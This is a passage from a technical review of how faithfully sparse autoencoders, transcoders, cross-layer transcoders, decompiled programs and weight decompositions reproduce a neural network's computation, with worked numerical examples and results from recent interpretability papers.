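| spurious correlation removal | whether removing a few features stops a classifier relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession | moderate changes, no steady trend |
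| targeted probe perturbation | whether removing one class's features affects only that class | scores close to the full-data SAE |

The choice of data can also affect the tests in opposite ways. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations for variety instead of at random, automated interpretability improved in 79% of comparisons, but loss recovered moved further from the full-data score.

The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, but even it had trouble distinguishing variants of the same SAE design, so it is better suited to detecting large differences than to ranking similar SAEs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting the reconstruction score along with agreement between dictionaries compared with a random baseline, agreement about when features are active on new text, and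 a check against known features or a practical task. This requires at least two training runs, whereas a reconstruction score needs only one.

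## What happens when extracted parts are compiled into a working network?

In nearly all the splicing tests so far, the SAE only reconstructed an activation, and the original network did the computing before and after it. Recompilation is a harder test because the new parts must do some of the computing, and each part after the first receives inputs that earlier parts have already altered. In the best-known attempt to replace all of a language model's MLP layers, the altered model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

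### How errors compound

Suppose the residual stream holds a single number, 10, and three layers each add half of what they receive. The stream goes from 10 to 15, then 22.5, then 33.75. We then replace each layer with a part that adds only 40% of what it receives, so its output is 20% too small.

| Layer | Original output | Replacement, given the original input | Replacement, given the altered input |
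|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 (20% short) | 4 (20% short) |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6 (20% short) | 5.6 (25% short) |
| 3 | 11.25 | 9 (20% short) | 7.84 (30% short) |

A researcher who tested each part separately would find an error of 20% every time, but in the working chain the third part is 30% short. Thresholds can make this worse. If a feature in the third part switches on only above 20, it is active in the original run, where the stream is at 22.5, and inactive in the altered run, where it is at 19.6. An error of 13% in the input has then removed the feature completely. (In a real transformer, normalisation would cancel a uniform shortfall like this one before the next layer, but errors in direction can build up in a similar way.)

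Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured the effect by splicing SAEs into the residual stream at four to seven layers in the same run. In one version of the test, each SAE received the clean activation from an untouched run. In the other, it received whatever the altered run delivered. They compared ordinary SAEs with their own design, which works as follows:

1. Fit a linear formula that predicts the activation at one chosen layer from the activation at the previous chosen layer.
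2. Subtract the prediction, and train the later layer's SAE only on the remainder.
3. To reconstruct the later activation, apply the formula to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output.

The aim is to stop each SAE from using features to represent information that the stream has carried forward. Depending on the spacing of the layers, these SAEs raised the loss on Gemma 2 9B by 0.026 to 0.058 with clean inputs, and by 0.743 to 1.093, at least twelve times as much, when they worked from each other's output. Ordinary SAEs working from each other's output raised it by 1.591 to 2.371, about twice as much again. With clean inputs, errors can't build up through the layers in between, because each reconstruction replaces the whole stream with one computed from the untouched run.

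The comparison between the designs is slightly uneven because each of the new reconstructions builds on the previous one. The last of seven layers can therefore draw on about 1,120 active features, while an ordinary SAE there has 160. On Pythia-1.4B with altered inputs, the new design also did better than ordinary SAEs only with 160 or 320 active features per layer, not with fewer. It explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every setting, so variance explained was again a poor guide to the loss.

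Adding up scores from single layers doesn't predict the joint damage either. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs at four layers together did much less damage than the sum of what each did alone, possibly because information dropped by the SAE at layer 6 can't be lost again at layer 12. The damage from the new design was closer to the sum, at least with 80 or more active features.

### Transcoders

An SAE on an MLP layer's output needs the original layer to run first, but a transcoder makes that layer unnecessary. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it almost the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but a different training loss:

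loss = ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the input to the MLP layer and z is the list of feature strengths. The transcoder learns to predict the layer's output instead of reconstructing x. Suppose the layer turns (3, 4) into (0, 5). A transcoder can imitate this with one feature that reads along (0.6, 0.8), which gives it a strength of 5, and writes along (0, 1). An SAE trained on the layer's output would receive (0, 5) as input and only have to copy it.

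Dunefsky and colleagues tested each transcoder by substituting it for the original layer and measuring the increase in loss. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs with similar sparsity. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

Transcoders also make it easier to calculate how features affect each other. If a later feature reads along (0.6, 0.8), the feature in the example contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4 to it. The 0.8 depends only on the weights, so only the 5 varies from text to text. With SAEs on either side of an MLP layer, the effect passes through the original neurons, so the strength of the connection also varies. Dunefsky and colleagues used the fixed connection strengths to work out what one early GPT-2 feature responds to without reading any example texts. The word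 pieces with the strongest direct connection to it included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

The L1 penalty can shrink a transcoder's output as it shrinks an SAE's, so the output's length matters here, as it does for an SAE on an MLP layer's output.

### Replacing every MLP layer

A cross-layer transcoder covers the whole network at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built one for a small 18-layer language model and another for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It computes its output in three steps:

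1. At each layer, a set of features reads the residual stream, and a JumpReLU determines their strengths.
2. Each feature writes to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, with a separate direction for each.
3. The predicted MLP output at a layer is the sum of everything that features at this layer and earlier ones write to it.

If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths at the first three layers, the prediction for the third layer is

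ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

Training a cross-layer transcoder minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off as a feature gets stronger. This penalty should therefore shrink strong features less than an L1 penalty does. Because one feature can write to many layers, the transcoder needn't learn a new feature each time the network strengthens the same signal. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer, although the original network may well use the longer path.

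Ameisen and colleagues built the full replacement model by replacing the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction and leaving the attention layers to run as usual on the altered stream. The transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the prompts. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

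The 50% match rate may be higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to avoid trivial cases. The rate also depends only on the top token, not on the rest of the distribution. If the original model gives two tokens 41% and 39%, a tiny error that reverses them counts as a failure, while a drop in the top token's probability from 79% to 30% counts as a success if no other token overtakes it. The test also kept the original attention layers, so even a perfect score would not mean that the features could do everything the network does. The result does show that an average error of about a tenth per layer can change half of a model's less confident predictions.

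Newer work has not removed the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still reports a match of only about 50% for full replacement. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both kinds of transcoder stayed close to the original vision transformer's performance when they replaced only late layers, but performance degraded when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

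*DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP layers it covers in image-generation models, at every generation step. Transcoders for SD3.5-medium had lower errors on the image stream than those for FLUX.1[dev], but they used 867 to nearly 3,000 active features per token, compared with 137 to 584 for FLUX.1[dev]. Feature strengths in SD3.5-medium were about ten times smaller, so the same sparsity penalty, λ, affected them less. The lower error is therefore partly due to using more active features.

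Full replacement also makes norm preservation harder to define. A researcher could rescale each predicted MLP output to the length of the original output, but this would require running the original network alongside the replacement. By the tenth layer, the replacement's residual stream also differs from the original's, so the original output's length may be wrong for the altered input.

### A replacement that always matches

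Because the full replacement model differs so much from the original, Ameisen and colleagues trace computations in a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), its normalisation factors and its MLP outputs.
2. Use the original activations to compute the features and their predicted MLP outputs.
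3. Subtract each predicted output from the real one to get an error vector for every token and layer.
4. Run the replacement with the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors, adding the recorded error vector to each predicted output.

When the compiled network adds the error vector (y − ŷ) to the features' prediction ŷ, the result matches the original output y exactly. If an MLP layer's real output is (2, 3, 6) and the features predict (0, 3, 4), the error vector is (2, 0, 2). If the features predicted (0, 0, 0), the error vector would be (2, 3, 6) and the match would still be exact. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* accordingly describes the local model as one that preserves the original MLP outputs. Even an untrained transcoder would give an exact match, so the match is no evidence that the features have recovered anything.

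The local model is useful because it simplifies the interactions between features. Once the attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, the starting token vectors and the error vectors. Researchers can graph these contributions and trace them back from a predicted token.

Freezing the normalisation can guarantee the right output for an undisturbed prompt while making the local model's response to a changed feature less accurate. Suppose the stream has a length of 7, and an intervention doubles it to 14. Live normalisation would divide by the new length and leave the next layer's input unchanged. The local model still divides by 7, so the next layer receives an input twice as large, and the effect can grow from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local model and the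 original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In later layers the differences grew, and the effects differed far more in length than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation is the cause.

### How much do the features carry?

Since the output always matches, one has to ask how much of it comes through features and how much through the error vectors. Ameisen and colleagues convert all contributions to positive numbers and scale them so that the inputs to each feature or output token add up to one. They then calculate two scores from the graph:

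- The completeness score is the share of inputs that come from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight on the parts of the graph that influence the output most.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error.

Suppose the output depends on feature B, B depends on feature A, and A depends on a token. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of the three stages, the completeness score is 80%. But the replacement score, which is the share that traces all the way back to the token, is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

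On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The separate transcoders supplied nearly the same share of each input, but their paths were longer, so errors could enter at more points. The replacement score is the better summary for anyone who wants a complete account, although neither score measures whether the features are the right ones.

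An average can also hide a prompt on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled tokens was error, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. A safety reviewer would want to understand this sort of prompt.

Fixed attention patterns leave another gap that the scores don't measure. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature active after the label "(B)". It did not show how the model picked 1945, apparently because the crucial step was deciding which tokens to attend to. The local model copies its attention patterns from the original run, so its features don't compute this step, which is the hardest part of the question.

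### Replacing features with their descriptions

The replacements so far use features' numerical strengths, and a person who reads only the labels doesn't have these. Paulo and Belrose tested the labels themselves in *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*:

1. They trained a transcoder to stand in for one MLP layer of a language model.
2. An automated system wrote a description of each feature.
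3. A second language model read each description and the surrounding text, and predicted how strongly the feature would be active.
4. They fed these predicted strengths to the transcoder's decoder, put the result back into the original model and measured the loss.

The loss increased about as much as it did when the layer's output was replaced with zeros, which is a score of roughly 0% on the loss-recovered scale with zero ablation as the baseline. An SAE on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results.

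Even a low false-positive rate could cause such a failure. Suppose a transcoder has 30,000 features, of which 50 should be active on a token. If the second model wrongly activates just 1% of the others, it adds about 300 false features to the 50 real ones. A description can therefore score well on a test of identifying which of a few texts activate a feature and still be far too vague to compute with.

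Paulo and Belrose conclude that descriptions must become more detailed to do substantially better than zero ablation. The experiment also shows that a transcoder's score doesn't carry over to the English labels for its features. The transcoder can reproduce much of a layer's effect with sparse features, but its score depends on their exact numbers and directions.

### Compiling programs into transformers, and back

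A language more precise than English may be a better target. RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Its "select" operation determines which positions in a text to look at, "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, and elementwise operations transform the values at each position separately.

Tracr, a compiler published by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, turns RASP programs into working transformers. A tester can compile a known program, give someone else only the weights, and compare the program they recover with the original. This will reveal if the recovered program gives the right outputs by a different method. Several groups have tried to recover programs from Tracr's networks. But Tracr builds these networks to mirror a program, and a transformer trained on examples may not contain a short program.

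Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method has four main parts:

1. Replace the divisor in each layer normalisation with a constant, which training adjusts to keep the network's predictions the same.
2. Rewrite the network as a program with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the attention heads. With constant divisors, the program is exactly equivalent to the network.
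3. Remove as many lines as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the original low.
4. Replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple named operations wherever the program still matches the network.

The complete program in the second step can be enormous, so in practice the method expands and prunes it in stages. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the complete program would have 16,201,616 lines, but pruning reduced it to three. Given the string "abac", the three-line program averages the tokens to get ½ for a and ¼ each for b and c, then outputs the character with the largest share. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task began with 56 lines and ended with an equivalent three-line program.

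Another of their programs copies a list with no repeated tokens. It first records which token precedes each position. Then it finds the position whose preceding token is the one it just wrote, and copies the token at that position. If the list is 4, 7, 2 and the program has just written 7, it finds that 2 comes after 7 and writes 2.

### Which transformers resisted

Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. They require at least 90%. This is much stricter than requiring 90% agreement on single tokens. With 50 scored positions and independent errors, the program and the network would have to agree about 99.8% of the time at each position to meet the threshold.

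They trained the transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Some learned methods that also worked on the longer inputs, and these were much easier to decompile:

| Kind of task | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

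The counts are of tasks, each judged by its best transformer. The method failed on three algorithmic tasks: copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even.

The method failed to decompile five transformers that worked on longer inputs, because their predictions changed too much when Huang and colleagues replaced the divisors in normalisation with constants. One of the five recognised brackets nested up to three deep. Task difficulty doesn't explain that failure, since the method decompiled the transformers for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep. The other four recognised strings without three zeros in a row, repetitions of "aaaa", repetitions of "abab", and strings that end in a zero followed only by twos. Normalisation in these small networks therefore does more than remove an irrelevant length, and a program that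 treats it as a fixed scale loses part of the computation.

The link between decompilation and success on longer inputs also weakened when the researchers trained ten transformers per task from different random starting points. On one copying task, all ten worked on longer inputs but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none worked on longer inputs, yet two could be decompiled.

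A match accuracy of 90% is mainly evidence about the network's outputs, since any correct program will match a transformer that is nearly always right. Huang and colleagues derived each program from the network's own weights, which is better evidence about its method, although they then pruned and refitted the program to preserve the predictions.

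## Can a replacement behave the same and compute differently?

Researchers have built small networks whose method they know exactly, trained replacements for them, and found that the replacements learned a different method. In a language model, where nobody knows the original method, a replacement that matches the outputs might also have learned a different one. Several tests therefore compare the steps of the two computations, and some newer methods decompose the network's own weights instead of training a replacement.

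### A transcoder that memorises one input

At Anthropic, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used the absolute value function, which drops minus signs and so turns (−0.5, 0.8) into (0.5, 0.8). A layer can compute this exactly with two neurons per dimension:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer on random inputs, in which each entry was either zero or a number between −1 and 1. It found the two features per dimension without difficulty. (He used a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong features, because an ordinary L1 penalty produced duplicates.)

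He then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), during training. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The features for the first three dimensions also rotated so that they no longer responded to p. The transcoder had therefore memorised p, whereas the original layer treats it like any other input.

A version with invented weights shows how a replacement can behave like the original but compute differently. The input has three dimensions and no negative values, so the original copies it. The memorising feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1). The feature for the first dimension has strength ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃) and writes (1, 0, 0), and the other two follow the same pattern.

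| Input | Original output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

If the training data consist mostly of inputs like the first two, the transcoder will score well. The sparsity penalty even favours it over the faithful solution, because it needs one active feature for (1, 1, 1) instead of three. Memorisation therefore requires both a repeated input and a penalty that rewards sparsity. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two. A language model may itself have memorised a passage that recurs in its training text, and then a feature for that passage would be correct. We can't tell from the transcoder's score whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

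The last row of the table suggests a remedy. Near (1, 1, 1), raising the first input affects only the first output of the original, but all three outputs of the transcoder. The Jacobian, the table of these sensitivities, therefore differs even where the outputs agree. Olah added a penalty for the difference:

‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

The full calculation would take a lot of compute, so he multiplied both Jacobians by random vectors and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. The memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the first three dimensions were still slightly rotated.

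Olah presents the note as very preliminary and sees two problems with the remedy. First, a transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially by using features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Second, if the original stores features in superposition, its Jacobian includes side effects of features sharing neurons, and a transcoder would have to copy those side effects to match it perfectly.

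In its most general form, the worry is that a transcoder could use any algorithm that gives the right outputs. Olah replies that transcoders have less freedom than this, because each one must reproduce the network's true state after a single nonlinear step. In the earlier sorting example, a program that had to match selection sort's list after every swap would have little choice but to perform selection sort. This is a good reply for transcoders that each replace one layer, though the absolute value example shows that they can still compute differently from the network within that layer. It is less reassuring if the replacement can compute a later state without using the one before it.

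### A computation that loses its middle step

Cross-layer transcoders can do this, because a feature that reads the stream at one layer can write to the outputs of all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the consequence on a network with hand-set weights. The network receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

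e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | true |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | false |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | false |

A cross-layer transcoder was trained on all sixteen possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations with a true answer, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four activated on a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding values. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept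 the computation in two steps.

The lookup table matches the original's state after each layer, so here Olah's safeguard doesn't ensure that the two share a mechanism. Setting e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer uses them reveals the difference. In the original, i becomes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 for every input, but in the replacement it is still 1 whenever the answer is true, because the first-layer features have already determined it.

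The training loss encourages the shortcut because letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty, which depends on the combined length of all the feature's writing directions. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 4. Penalising each layer's direction separately would remove this advantage. One person who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

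### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained on their joint loss had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the traced influence on the predicted token came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, while with separate transcoders the influence built up steadily with depth. This fits the shorter paths that Ameisen and colleagues found with cross-layer transcoders.

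The most detailed comparison uses the MIT software licence, which includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the separate transcoders' circuit, this prediction came from two groups of features, one promoting forms of the word "sell" and one promoting present-tense verbs. Changing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These features also responded to 11 of 20 other lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 control texts. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features. Its circuit suggested that the model had simply memorised the passage, whereas the separate transcoders' circuit suggested that the model used general grammar with some memorised corrections.

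Changing the verb features changes Gemma's output, but this doesn't prove that the model normally uses them to complete the MIT licence. The separate transcoders may have split a memorised step into parts that look general. The two replacements for Gemma also came from different research groups, so other differences in training might contribute to the contrast. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* calls its evidence from real models preliminary.

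### Would unfamiliar inputs expose the difference?

A reader of the Boolean work objected that a different circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. For example, with a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives e = 3 and therefore i = 2, although c XOR d is false. There is no particular reason to expect a lookup table fitted to sixteen combinations to return 2. This test is easy, and it would also be useful in language models, where researchers could run the replacement on kinds of text missing from its training data.

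One of the researchers agreed that it was a good test but thought faithfulness requires more. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, so comparing their answers, even on unfamiliar inputs, would not reveal that they compute differently.

The right standard depends on how the explanation will be used. Two programs that always agree are equally good for predicting outputs, but someone who wants to disable or repair one step needs to know whether that step exists. Intervening in the middle of a network in effect gives the later layers an unfamiliar input, so it can reveal differences that no ordinary input reveals. Failures on unfamiliar inputs can also be misleading, because a replacement whose main steps are correct may still fail on them if it was poorly trained.

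### Can an intervention vouch for a substitute?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation drawn from a replacement model is first an explanation of the replacement, and that it holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful. They compare this to biologists' use of model organisms, where applying a conclusion about one animal to another depends on how similar the two are. If matching outputs are the only evidence that the replacement is similar to the original, two different mechanisms that produce those outputs would count as equally faithful.

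Šekrst and Geld's best example of a stronger test involves Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph built from a cross-layer transcoder showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". The researchers replaced this feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The original model produced this answer, so the intervention would probably have failed if the Texas step existed only in the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld conclude that such a test reduces the dependence on the substitute but doesn't remove it, because the researchers are still manipulating the transcoder's features.

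That seems right, although the comparison with biology understates what interpretability researchers can do. Because the original network is always available, they can make the same change in it and in the replacement, then compare every later activation. This is a much finer comparison than checking for a single correct answer such as "Sacramento". When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects in the two networks agreed fairly well one layer after the change and less well in later layers.

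An intervention can also show that a state matters without showing what it represents. Šekrst and Geld discuss experiments in which Anthropic researchers looked for a model's belief that it was being tested. Their measure of this belief rose and fell as expected when they steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. But a state that tracks artificial-looking prompts, or the formatting of benchmarks, would have changed in the same way.

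The measure in that case came from a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. The claim about the decision could then be false without affecting the reconstruction, so a good score shows that the description identifies the activation, but not whether the description explains it.

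### Checking the steps as well as the output

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn the demand for matching steps into conditions that one can measure. They treat an explanation as a program with as many steps as the network has parts. Because the program works with symbols and the network with activations, the researcher must also supply a function that translates each activation into symbols and one that translates back. Four conditions, which they call axioms, must then hold for nearly all inputs:

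| Axiom | What the tester does | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | runs the program from the start up to some step | the network's internal state at that point |
| Component equivalence | reads the state from the network and runs only the program's next step | the network's next internal state |
| Prefix replaceability | puts the program's state into the network and lets the remaining layers run | the network's normal output |
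| Component replaceability | does the same after replacing only one part of the network | the network's normal output |

Each axiom's score, ε, is the share of inputs on which the match fails. Splicing in a single SAE is closest to component replaceability, because it changes the network in one place and compares the result at the output. Testing each part separately isn't enough, because errors can build up from step to step, as they did in the earlier chain of replaced layers.

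To test the axioms, Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(A or B) and (B or not C)" can be, because it is true whenever B is. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of the test set. Its first layer turned the text into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons responded to formulas satisfied by particular assignments of true and false, and strong activity in any one of these neurons was enough to produce the answer "satisfiable".

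Their simpler description of these neurons lists some assignments for each one and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. Their more complex description uses a decision tree, which can also capture assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Description of the neurons | Wrong final answer | Wrong internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 0.29% | 30.9% |
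| Decision trees | 1.28% | 18.2% |

The simple lists match the network's answers better but its neurons worse, so a researcher who compared only outputs would have chosen the less accurate account of the mechanism. This is probably because one active neuron is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable", so a description that predicts the wrong active neurons still gives that answer.

The result of a replacement test also depends on how the program's state is translated back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value exceeded 0.5, but gave active neurons a value of 2 when they inserted the program's state into the network. Without this amplification, the final answer changed on about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13% with the simple lists. A program with the right symbols can therefore fail a replacement test because the inserted activations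 are too small, or pass with activations stronger than the network normally produces.

Whether two internal states count as equivalent depends on how finely one compares them. The researchers also tested a published explanation of a transformer that does modular addition. It passed perfectly when they treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect later on. When they instead rounded the values at one step to one decimal place, it failed on every input. The looser comparison ignores differences that don't affect the output, but someone studying the mechanism may want to know about those differences.

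All four axioms also depend on the chosen set of inputs and on how the researcher divides the network into parts. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They note that two earlier frameworks, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, focus on the effects of interventions and tend not to compare internal states directly. Comparing states and testing interventions complement each other, because states can match on ordinary inputs even when they arise in different ways, as in the Boolean network.

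### Taking apart the network's own weights

A transcoder has its own weights, which need not correspond to anything in the original. Weight decomposition avoids this by splitting the original weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), developed mainly at Goodfire. Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction from the activation and writes along one other direction:

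W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

v is the direction that a subcomponent reads, u is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't cover. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent has importance g, the tester may set its strength anywhere from g to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 must therefore stay as it is, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The network's output should stay the same for every permitted combination of strengths.

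This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5, so the method has to count both as important.

The stricter rule also excludes lookup tables. For every training text, one could invent a component that produces the right output for that text and call it important only there. Reconstruction would be perfect, but anyone could write these components without examining the network. Under VPD's rule, the components for all other texts may be switched on at the same time, and they would interfere with the right output.

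Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, with an average of 205 per token. The table gives the loss without Δ and the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| original network | 2.71 | 100% |
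| all, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| all, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.72 with every piece switched on is weak evidence about mechanism, because the pieces add up to nearly the original weights however they are divided. The lower rows test the claim that a few pieces suffice for each token. The researchers also searched for the most damaging combination of strengths, changing only the pieces the method had labeled unimportant. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some of these pieces can have a drastic effect together.

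Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness would be desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit faint interference from parts that hardly matter in practice, and they haven't settled how much is enough. They also call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" for mechanistic faithfulness, and acknowledge that they haven't yet explained how the subcomponents interact at the network's nonlinearities. According to the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the adversarial search seemed important for finding which subcomponents affect an output.

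Editing the model's own weights provides more direct evidence, because the result doesn't depend on a substitute for the model. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". When the researchers edited the weights to change the subcomponent's output, the model completed emoticons as shocked faces, with an "o" for the mouth. This shows that the subcomponent influences emoticons, but a different division of the same matrix might have supported a similar edit.

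Weights, like activations, can have more than one exact decomposition. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers can be split into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It can also be split into a piece that reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a piece that reads and writes along (0.8, −0.6). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a GPT-2 matrix exactly in two ways, once with a standard factorisation and once with randomly chosen writing directions.

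Their own method replaces a matrix W with a product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each unit between A and B reads from and writes to only a few numbers. The method needed fewer connections than the exact factorisations to preserve the network's behaviour on several tasks. That makes its circuits simpler to describe, but doesn't establish that the original network uses the same units.

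The fitting procedure normally minimises the error in the matrix's output on typical activations, ‖hW − hAB‖², where h is the activation. A variant needs no data and minimises the error in the weights, ‖W − AB‖². On the GPT-2 matrix, with three quarters of the connections removed, the variant had a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the standard version. The standard version still predicted text better, because it was most accurate in the directions found in real activations. Closeness to the original weights therefore does not guarantee similar behaviour.

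When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. They then adjusted the factors' non-zero values to predict text better, which lowered the loss to 3.44. This training was for correct predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the product of the factors could end up far from the original weights. A sparse model of the same size, trained from scratch with other researchers' method, reached 3.45. Its weights don't come from GPT-2, so a loss at this level can't show that a replacement has kept GPT-2's mechanisms.

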